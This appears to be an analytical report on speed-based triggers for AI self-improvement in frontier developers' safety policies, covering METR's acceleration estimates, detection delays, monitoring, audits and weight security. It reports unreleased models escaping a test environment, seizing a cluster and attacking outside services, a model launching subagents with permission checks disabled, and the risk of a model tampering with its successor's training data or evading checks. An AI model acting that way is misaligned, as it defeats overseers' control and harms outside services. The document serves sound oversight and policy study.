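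The fivefold threshold in OpenAI's Critical condition applies to generational improvements such as the step from o1 to o3. Much of that step came from reinforcement learning, so a record of pretraining loss would have missed most of it. A developer could therefore see its pretraining loss fall seven times as fast without being near the threshold, or cross the threshold while its loss hardly moved.

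OpenAI did not rely on a trend to determine that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the lower High level, which concerns usefulness to researchers. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first externally deployed model to meet that level, so OpenAI must have judged that the earlier GPT-6 Astra fell short. The company could make such a judgement before release, whereas a finding about the pace of research would have had to wait for later models.

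### Anthropic's changing estimate

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about pace than OpenAI has, and its assessment changed considerably during 2026. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all of the company's AI research. Anthropic's usual tests could no longer provide much evidence for this conclusion. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal suite of AI research problems. It scored 0.613 on a second suite, where a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

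Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its staff whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software around a model) would more likely than not turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none thought so. They said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

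To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic estimated how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. Its best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year, but it had low confidence in this and described the work as early-stage. The estimate is compatible with the finding on productivity, since a productivity gain need not speed up progress by as much. But a method this uncertain could also have missed a real acceleration.

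METR reviewed the report in May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Correcting this changes little. If all 16 people surveyed say no, up to about 17% of staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence, and with 15 people the figure is about 18%. These figures assume random selection, but Anthropic deliberately chose people from varied roles, and a survey this small is weak evidence in any case. METR (2026) also warned, in its own survey, that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

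METR's objection to the argument as a whole was more important than the missing answer. Anthropic had reasoned that risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that risk was very low.

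METR eventually accepted the conclusion because it had its own test results and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field since its release. The second reason is sensible, but it depends on months of the model being in use, so nobody could have had that evidence in February, when Anthropic had to decide. METR asked for larger and better-worded surveys and for other evidence that could serve as "more leading indicators". METR's updated review also notes that the report relies substantially on evidence the public can't see, including the monitoring for acceleration.

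Mythos Preview followed in April and was the first model to make the trend itself look different. It scored well above the old trend line on Anthropic's version of the ECI, a gain of at least half a year of normal progress in about two months. Staff estimates had also risen, to a median of about four times in the March poll. But Mythos Preview appears to belong to a larger class of model than the Opus series. A larger model can produce a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old rate, and one model is not enough to tell whether that has happened.

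The next risk report came out in August and covered models as they stood on 15 July, so its evidence was about a month old. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

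METR has the stronger argument, because no measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader who learns only that the figure is below the threshold will assume a comfortable margin, when in fact Anthropic could not say which side it was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also read the private report, so this disagreement came more from judgement than from missing data.

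Anthropic's estimates continued to rise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a card for one of the smaller Haiku models. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz says that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single step at Mythos and no change in the rate. The acceleration was therefore easiest to see for people with access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

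### METR's outside assessment

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

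Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3.

The width of that interval provides a check on the worked example. METR had about a year of data after the break, and its interval is 1.3 wide. For a doubling, with a 3-point scatter and a reading every two months, the formula gives an interval about 1.2 wide after a year. With the smaller scatter of Epoch AI's record-setters, the interval would be less than 0.5 wide. METR had to estimate the old trend as well as the new one, which adds uncertainty, but the comparison suggests that the longer delays in the table are more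 accurate for a single company.

The estimate also depends heavily on choices of method that the interval doesn't account for. Under other reasonable methods, METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gave only 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

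METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The remaining fifth is enough to affect whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which is twice the rate of progress the company would expect without significant AI contributions. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and a fifth of the increase would have happened anyway, the rate without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as without AI, which is below the threshold. Yet Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted by Mowshowitz). Given METR's wide range, neither conclusion is unreasonable.

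Other readers doubt that AI was the main cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread begun in 2024 that now also discusses METR's assessment, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when their rate of progress roughly doubled. Nobody attributed that break to AI doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, and the industry's best scores have not accelerated a second time. On this view, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast, but its trigger should not fire, because AI automation did not cause the change.

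dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, takes a middle position. In a redrawn version of METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. METR has argued against a jump with no change in the rate afterwards, but this version includes both. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's internal use of Mythos contributed a moderate acceleration on top of the jump.

The public data do not show which of these accounts is right, and the private data may not either. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain. nostalgebraist's explanation fits the start of the break well, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed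 to the acceleration in late 2025. That explanation is less convincing for the summer of 2026, by which time Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

The length of the detection delay depends on which account is right. If the pace doubled in October 2025, Anthropic missed the change in its February report, four months later, and put the factor just below two in its August report, after nine months. Outsiders heard "about twice" after thirteen months. That is somewhat worse than the formula predicts. If AI's contribution became large only in the spring of 2026, as usage figures suggest, Anthropic had a nearly correct estimate within a few months and the public waited about half a year. Even so, well-informed people were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for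 the year, according to Mowshowitz.

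## What can be built before the trigger fires

A company keeps training models during the months it spends gathering evidence that its research has sped up. Two premises of the argument are that the company can build a successor in that time with the present model's help, and that some safeguards have to be in place before it does.

### What the present model contributes

The current model can help with most of the work of building its successor. Researchers choose training algorithms by running experiments, and agents now write and run many of these. Models can write or filter some of the training data. Reinforcement learning also needs training environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic grader that assigns rewards, and a model can write both the task and the grader. It can also write safety tests for the successor and grade the answers. Anthropic expects that by the time its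 threshold for automated research is met, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments.

A successor model is built on accelerated research if some of its algorithms, data, environments or tests would have been ready later, or never, without the present model. This requires much less than a model designing its successor alone, and Anthropic still sees a gap between today's AI and a system that could design its successor alone.

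A model can do a large share of the work while saving little time. Suppose a model writes most of the code for its successor's training run, but the run has to wait for new chips and would have started on the same day without the model's help. The model has saved no time, but a flaw or hidden instruction in its code could still end up in the successor.

### An illustrative timeline

The numbers in this example are invented, except the detection delay, which comes from the earlier calculation for a doubled rate. A model enters internal use in month 0. Research speed rises evenly from the baseline to double the baseline by month 6, then stays there. The successor's training starts in month 4. The company's trigger is a doubling of research speed from the baseline. The company needs seven months after month 6 to confirm the doubling, so the trigger fires in month 13.

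Over the first six months, research runs at an average of 1.5 times baseline speed, which gives 9 months of baseline progress. The next seven months at double speed add 14 more. By month 13 the company has made 23 months of progress, and nine months have passed since it began training the successor. If training and testing take five months, staff have been using the successor since month 9. The example assumes that using the successor does not speed up research any further, an assumption that favors the trigger.

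The speed-up helps the successor less than one might think from these totals. By month 4, the company has made about 5.3 months of progress, only 1.3 more than it would have made without AI. Later stages of training benefit more. If reinforcement learning starts in month 7, it can use 11 months of progress. A second successor that starts training in month 9, four months before the trigger fires, can use 15 months of progress from the start.

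The last three columns of the table show how many months the successor has been in training or use when the trigger fires, for different detection delays and starting dates.

| Detection delay | Trigger fires | Baseline progress by then | Training starts in month 4 | Training starts in month 8 | Training starts in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | month 7 | 11 months | 3 | not started | not started |
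| 3 months | month 9 | 15 months | 5 | 1 | not started |
| 7 months | month 13 | 23 months | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 9.5 months | month 15.5 | 28 months | 11.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The argument fails in three of the twelve cases, because the trigger fires before training starts. This happens only when detection is fast and training starts late. If training starts in month 4, even instant detection would come two months late, because research would not yet have reached double speed.

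For some safeguards, the trigger only has to fire before anyone uses the successor. If training starts in month 4 and training and testing take five months, the detection delay must be less than three months. Anthropic's trigger could also fire on a forecast, and a confident forecast in month 3 would come a month before training starts.

The late starting dates look unrealistic for the leading companies in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came about two months after Opus 4.6. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic had already built an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 by August, when it still estimated its speed-up at less than a doubling. So if a trigger waits for a measured doubling, it seems safe to assume that a successor can arrive before it fires.

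### OpenAI's fivefold condition

OpenAI's speed condition requires the fivefold pace to last for "several months". If "several" means six, the company makes 30 months of progress before the condition can be met, 24 more than it would have made at the normal pace. In OpenAI's example, a generation of models takes four weeks at this speed, so six generations would fit into the six months.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, puts the figure at roughly three years of progress at the old rate. It takes "several" to mean six months and assumes that research stops accelerating once it reaches five times the old rate. Six months at that speed yields two and a half years of progress. The post does not show its calculation, so the extra half-year may just be rounding, or it may come from the time needed to reach fivefold speed. If research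 sped up evenly from 1 to 5 times the old rate over two months, it would average 3 times the old rate and add six months of progress, bringing the total to exactly three years.

The discrepancy matters less than the assumptions the two figures share. If the rise to fivefold speed takes six months, as the rise to double speed did in the timeline, it adds 18 months of progress. The company would then make four years of progress in the calendar year before the condition is met. According to the post, acceleration also probably wouldn't stop at five. If speed rose evenly from 5 to 10 over the next six months, they alone would add 45 months of progress. If "several" means three months, constant fivefold speed adds only 15 months, so the answer depends as much on the condition's wording as on any fact about AI.

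The six months are probably long enough to measure a fivefold rate, and OpenAI could act earlier under its clause about a superhuman research agent.

### Safeguards that a company can add in weeks

OpenAI's response to Astra's cyber capabilities is the best recent example of a company adding safeguards in a hurry. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and it treated this as enough reason to act. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August and by 1 September had judged the safeguards sufficient for release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

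Four weeks understates how long the work took, because OpenAI had already begun hardening its research systems after an incident in July. According to the think tank IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment that month, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Even with this head start, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold in mid-August and was holding back some smaller experimental runs in September.

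Monitoring was quick to add because it mostly takes software and computing power. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After incidents of its own, Anthropic also expanded offline monitoring, which reviews activity after it happens, to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

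If the model in the timeline tampered with its successor's training data in month 5, a monitor installed in month 13 would miss it. The company could search old logs for signs of it, but only if it had kept them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for the comprehensive logging planned under the company's policy. Logging has to be running before training begins, even if the tools for searching the logs improve later.

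### Checking a model's influence on its successor

A company can inspect a finished successor model, but the evidence may be compromised if the current model helped produce the safety tests. For this reason, Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence at the automated-research threshold, including an analysis of whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic has tried one direct check. It reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training, looking for serious conflicts with the published principles for Claude's behaviour. The review found nothing that existing checks were not already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on another sample also found nothing. These results are mildly reassuring, but *Previous goals* describes the aim as finding conflicts that Claude itself could detect.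 The check could therefore miss a subtle change that Claude did not recognise or, in the worst case, chose not to report. Because it covers only a sample, it could also miss a small number of altered examples.

Another Anthropic project verifies that an output came from a particular set of model weights. The company built a working prototype by the end of September 2026 and now signs all its internal token traffic. Signatures help if an attacker secretly replaces or modifies a model. They don't protect against a genuine model with bad aims, because its outputs would carry valid signatures. The company also cannot later establish the origin of outputs it never signed.

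Timing is a problem for audits too. Under a goal it retired in October, Anthropic planned to audit the behaviour of notable new internal models, but the officer responsible for its safety policy could allow temporary internal use before the audit finished, and usually would. A model could therefore start contributing to its successor before its own audit was complete.

If a late check does find tampering, the company can discard the successor and train it again. In the timeline, that could mean losing nine months of work, and more if the successor has already helped with other models. Late checks are still worth having, but the later they happen, the more work a company loses by acting on them, which may make it reluctant to believe a bad result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before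 any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A rule like this would apply during the successor's training, however fast research is moving.

### How long security takes

Strong protection of model weights takes much longer to build. RAND, whose 2024 report introduced the security levels that Google and Anthropic refer to, warned that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require investments "starting today". The highest level, SL5, is meant to have a plausible chance of stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March, focuses on the parts of SL5 that a company has to plan years ahead. It concludes that a company would have to start immediately to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

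Several of these parts are physical, and faster AI research does little to speed up construction or staff vetting. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights would be kept in separate enclaves, each in a single building with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. AI chips need security features that take years to develop, and a company has to approach the manufacturer during chip design. Staff with the most sensitive access need deep vetting, which private companies may be unable to do well enough without government help.

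SL5 is stricter than the frameworks require at these thresholds. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has accelerated AI development, and Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendation would probably need security at roughly level 4. So the SL5 draft is weak evidence about how long a company would need to comply with its own framework.

Anthropic's broad programme of security improvements was under way by May 2026, and its roadmap sets a target of July 2027, which allows at least 14 months to complete "a strong majority" of the listed improvements. Anthropic also planned to finish a preliminary study of isolated networks by 15 May 2026, but moved the date to 30 September to put staff on the broader programme. In May it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, and by October it had built prototype environments but had not focused on the matching physical security.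 Yet it thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, before the main security programme is due to finish. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so its schedule is similarly tight if it wants SL5.

Suppose the company in the timeline needs two years for a security upgrade and starts when the trigger fires in month 13. It finishes in month 37, and if research continues at double speed, it will have made 71 months of baseline progress by then. The SL5 group proposes doing the slow work in advance, so that a company can activate full security within six months of deciding to. With that preparation, the company completes the upgrade in month 19, after 35 months of progress. This cuts the time its models are exposed after the trigger from 24 months to six.

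A halt in development would limit further progress but would not protect models that already exist. OpenAI's halt could also be short, because its threshold table requires the company to stop only until it has specified adequate controls, which could take far less time than building them. Elsewhere, however, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is in development. The framework also addresses slow preparation at the High level, and since GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that level, the preparation should now be well advanced.

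### External review

A company can arrange an outside review after a trigger fires, but the review may describe a model that is no longer the company's best. METR's objections to Anthropic's February report became public only on 8 May, after the more capable Mythos Preview had appeared.

Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but its policy requires a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. The company publishes these reports every three to six months, so if the trigger fired just after one of them, the first required review could come out four to seven months later, around months 17 to 20 of the timeline. Anthropic can move faster, and its voluntary reviews show that it sometimes will. It must also publish its own analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly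 greater risks than those it has already analysed.

Reviewers also need time to build up access and knowledge, as METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. A company in that position would have to find an evaluator before a review could begin.

### If research speeds up gradually

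If research speeds up gradually, a company should notice smaller increases before the speed doubles, which would give it some time to prepare. The timeline therefore exaggerates how long the company would remain unaware, because readings from the first six months also contain evidence of the rise. With the same monthly readings and 3-point scatter as before, a line fitted to all the data since month 0 should pass the test at about month 9. But its slope would be only about 1.7 times the old one, because it averages over the slower early months. The company would know about the speedup four months before it could establish a doubling, but its trigger would not yet require any action.

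A slower rise gives more time for preparation, but it also lets more successors arrive before the trigger fires. Suppose research speed takes two years to double. The company makes 36 months of progress at the baseline rate in those 24 months, and another 14 during the seven-month detection delay. If it starts training a new model every six months from month 4, it has started five by the time the trigger fires in month 31. Each is a smaller step than it would be in a sudden acceleration, and testers can learn from one before the next arrives. The company could also finish a two-year security upgrade before the trigger fires if it started by month 7, when research was running at about 1.3 times the baseline.

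Gradual acceleration gives a company extra time to prepare if it acts on partial evidence. A company that waited for a confirmed doubling in the rate of progress would waste most of that time. This is part of the case for separate warning levels. Anthropic set several of its security and monitoring goals in February 2026, when its best estimate was that progress had been steady.

### If computing power holds research back

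A shortage of computing power could also weaken the argument. If researchers have to wait for chips, a capable model speeds up research less, so both the dangers of rapid progress and the evidence for it arrive later. IFP considers it possible that even fully automating AI research would only keep capabilities growing at their current rate.

The delays would not be equal, though, because a smaller speed-up is harder to detect. Suppose a chip shortage limits research to 1.5 times its baseline speed, which it reaches in month 6. By month 13 the company is five months ahead of where it would have been without AI, instead of the ten it would have gained without the shortage. But recognising a 50% increase takes nearly eleven months rather than seven. By about month 17, when the company can tell that research is faster, it is seven months ahead. A trigger set at a doubling would still not fire,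 which may be the right result for harms that come only from pace.

The shortage might also delay the successor's training, which would help the trigger more. In the timeline, however, a seven-month detection delay would be short enough only if training started nine months later, in month 13. Meanwhile the company could accumulate ideas it had tested only in small experiments, then apply many of them at once when a new data centre opened. Its next model would be a large jump, and the company could not tell at first whether the trend had changed.

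Even when chips are scarce, the current model can write its successor's code and grade its tests. If automation only maintained the current pace of progress, a possibility IFP raises, models could do nearly all the work of building their successors without ever setting off a trigger based on speed.

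## How adoption, measurement and baseline choices affect the trigger

A developer decides how widely its staff use a model, how to measure the effect, and which baseline rate of progress to compare the result with. Any of these decisions can delay a speed-based trigger, or keep it from ever firing, without any change in the model. A company acting in good faith might limit a model's use for security reasons, skip an expensive trial and choose the baseline its researchers find most sensible, and those choices would largely determine when its own safeguards apply.

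### Two companies with the same model

Suppose two companies have identical models that make tasks five times faster. The first company uses its model for 70% of research time and the second for 35%. By the formula for partial adoption, research at the first company runs 2.27 times as fast as it would without AI, and research at the second runs 1.39 times as fast. If both have promised stronger security once research speed doubles, only the first has to provide it. But a thief who stole the weights from the second company would get the same model, and could use it for 70% of research or more.

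Restricting access to a few people can hide a large local speed-up. Suppose 50 of a company's 500 researchers may use the model, and each of them works 2.27 times as fast. On average, the company's researchers work only about 1.13 times as fast. But if those 50 are the team building the model's successor, that project moves at more than double speed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic first deployed its unreleased Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. This was a sensible precaution, but a company-wide measure of acceleration would have provided little information about the model at that stage.

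A company can also slow its research by giving more of its chips to customers. Suppose the first company cuts research from 60% of its computing power to 40% because a product has become popular. If research speed varies with the square root of computing power, it falls by about 18%, from 2.27 times the old rate to 1.85. The company is now below a threshold it had passed, even though its model and staff haven't changed. It could move the chips back quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by more than half in a week.

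The second company could also catch up suddenly. If a competitor's release persuades its managers to open the model to everyone, use might rise from 35% to 70% in a month, which would make research 63% faster. The detection delay would start only then. Suppose the company's benchmark scores had been rising by 14 points a year, and progress sped up as much as research did. With monthly readings and a 3-point scatter, the company would need about nine months to recognise the change, according to the earlier formula. During that time, a model that could always have doubled the company's research speed would still have the weaker protection.

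### When limiting use is a safeguard

Limiting a model's use can itself be a safeguard, in which case the second company's later trigger may be justified. Slower research gives testers more time with each generation, and a model that does less of the research has fewer chances to tamper with its successor. But limited use does little to protect the weights from theft, so it can replace only some of the other safeguards.

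A limit on use works only if the company has committed to it, monitors whether people and agents keep to it, and can lift it only after a review. Without a commitment, low use may just reflect habit, which can change in a month. Without monitoring, the company may not know how much its staff rely on the model. The monitoring has to cover agents because they can start other agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

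The review matters most, because the danger returns when the company lifts the limit. Before doubling the model's share of the work, the company should estimate how fast research would then run and put the safeguards for that speed in place. The second company in the example has made no such promise, and its staff simply use the model less.

Anthropic's policy ties some duties to how a model is used. Its risk reports must cover, at a minimum, any internal model that the company is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". But this only requires a report, which can come after the deployment. Anthropic has also begun to review models before internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, these reviews are much shorter than later ones, consist mostly of discussions among key staff, and rely mainly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. They are a useful check on whether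 to start using a model, but a decision to double its use would need a separate check.

### Occurrence and determination

A trigger can apply when acceleration occurs or when the company determines that it has occurred. Suppose research passes the threshold in March, but the company does not conclude this until October. Under the first rule, the safeguards were due in March and the company is seven months late. Under the second, they are due in October and the company has complied throughout. If it never reached a conclusion, it would never have to introduce them.

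Anthropic uses the second form. Its threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on each risk assessment, and the officer also interprets the policy where judgement is needed. Google's and OpenAI's speed conditions are instead met when the events they describe happen, even if no one has confirmed them.

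This difference is smaller in practice because most of the evidence is inside the company, so outsiders could rarely show that the event had occurred before the company said so. The wording still matters for honest staff. If safeguards are due from the moment of acceleration, a slow investigation puts the company in breach, which gives staff a reason to start early and leave a margin.

Anthropic must seek a full external review only for models that it has concluded are past the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that a model falls short, it has no duty to arrange the review most likely to correct the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in any case, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report. Anthropic does sometimes accept more scrutiny than its policy requires, as when METR read the private version of that report.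 The policy provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly objects to the policy's reliance on "strong arguments" for safety, since each company would presumably judge its own. Having someone else judge them also has problems. Mowshowitz accepts that a government with the power to decide could use that power as leverage over the companies, and Anthropic says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

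### Missing and ambiguous evidence

To tell whether its research has doubled in speed, a company needs to know how fast it used to be. If nobody recorded that, the company can reconstruct part of the answer by testing old models on new benchmarks or looking up release dates, but it cannot go back and measure its researchers' work at the time. For example, OpenAI's record of experiments per researcher starts in January 2025, but its safety framework makes its comparisons with 2024, so that record cannot supply the baseline.

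Without a trial, a company also has trouble separating AI's contribution from everything else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. A company that has not tried this has to rely more on judgement. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 2*, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April and found gains above the previous trend, but attributed them to advances by human researchers and concluded that the threshold did not apply. It was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. Someone who saw the same scores and gave AI more of the credit could have reached the opposite conclusion.

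When the evidence is ambiguous, whoever sets the trigger has to choose between risking safeguards that come too early and risking safeguards that come too late. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the old rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the rule required safeguards unless the data ruled out a doubling, they would be due now. If it used the best estimate, the company would be just below the threshold. If it required the whole interval to be above 2, the company could wait for years, even with research running at more than double speed.

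Anthropic's policy does not specify which of these rules applies to the rate of progress. For the cause, it requires only that a substantial role for AI automation be "plausible". Doubt about the cause therefore favours adding safeguards, but doubt about the rate will often favour waiting, unless Anthropic acts on what it expects, as the policy allows. The 2024 version was stricter. It required an affirmative case that models were sufficiently far from the thresholds, so missing evidence counted against the company. Under the current wording, missing evidence can leave the threshold unmet. METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate to establish the report's conclusion, but the policy did not require any safeguard in response.

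A company can still choose to act when it is unsure. Earlier that month, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an older threshold. It published the kind of sabotage risk report it had promised for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than rely only on its own subjective assessment. If it had wanted only to avoid a burdensome finding, it could have stopped at the assessment.

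### Whether companies have to measure

Anthropic has the clearest duty to investigate. Its regular risk reports must include evidence about what its models can do and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. However, its policy does not require a trial, a particular measure of progress or a recorded baseline. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will decide whether it has passed a threshold.

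Google's speed condition compares the present rate of progress with historical rates, and OpenAI's compares it with 2024, but neither specifies how to measure the present rate. OpenAI's condition also depends on what counts as a model generation. If the company releases a small improvement every two weeks, someone has to decide how many add up to the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI has so far published more about its pace than its speed condition requires, so the gap is mostly in its obligations.

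Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking how far they have automated their research. The measures they consider fairly straightforward include the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes on computing. These would reveal some of the choices in the two-company example, such as moving chips to customers, but they do not measure how much faster research has become. Trials come closer to measuring this, but they cost much more because skilled participants are expensive. Their results are also hard to compare across years because participants differ in skill. A company on a reasonable budget could therefore easily collect a lot of data on automation but very little on acceleration.

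Good-faith measurement can also delay detection. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its main assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step, though it judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. The longer interval and the weaker tests both made it more likely that the company would notice a dangerous ability late.

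### Anthropic's July 2026 baseline

On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold to clarify the baseline. Under the revision, AI does not cross the threshold if it makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or falling because something else is holding research back.

Suppose a company's fastest sustained progress without AI was a 9-fold effective scale-up a year, the figure in the policy's own illustration. Research has since become harder, and without AI the rate would now be half that, a 3-fold scale-up a year (two such years give 3 × 3 = 9). AI doubles the current rate, but this only brings it back to 9-fold a year. To meet the threshold, the company must progress at twice the higher of the two baselines, 9-fold a year, which means an 81-fold scale-up a year, or four times the current rate without AI.

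More generally, let *p* be the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly and *c* the rate the company would have now without AI. The threshold is 2 × max(*p*, *c*). The table sets *p* at 1 and gives the speed-up AI has to provide to reach the threshold at different values of *c*.

| Present rate without AI | Rate that meets the threshold | Speed-up AI must provide |
|---|---|---|
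| 1.5 | 3 | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 times |

At the company that moved a third of its research chips to customers, AI still makes research 2.27 times as fast as it would be without AI, because having fewer chips slows research in both cases. But its research now runs at only 1.85 times the old rate, so it falls short by this test. A commercial decision about chips can therefore affect whether a company meets a safety threshold, even if nobody involved was thinking about safety.

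Anthropic made the revision because it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making AI research faster. If other factors have been slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. This is a fair point about dangers that come from the pace of progress, because testers have as long as before to examine each model if new ones arrive no faster.

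The objection is that the slowdown might not last. Suppose a chip shortage had halved the rate of progress, and a new data centre ends the shortage. The rate without AI returns to its old level, and because AI still doubles it, progress soon runs at twice the old rate. The company crosses its threshold with a model it already had, and has to start on safeguards it could have been preparing for months. If the slowdown came from research becoming harder, it would be more likely to last, and Anthropic's position would be stronger. Mowshowitz doubts that growing difficulty has hidden much of AI's effect so far, calling that explanation "a stretch".

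The revision also means that AI must contribute more to progress before the warning comes. In the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a "potential early warning" of a regime in which effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. With a 9-fold annual baseline, a thousandfold year is about 3.1 times the normal rate, so the lower end of that range is not far above a doubling. If research without AI has slowed to half its old rate, AI must already be providing a fourfold speed-up when the warning comes. If the slowdown then ended, progress would run at four times the old rate, which is above the lower end of the range.

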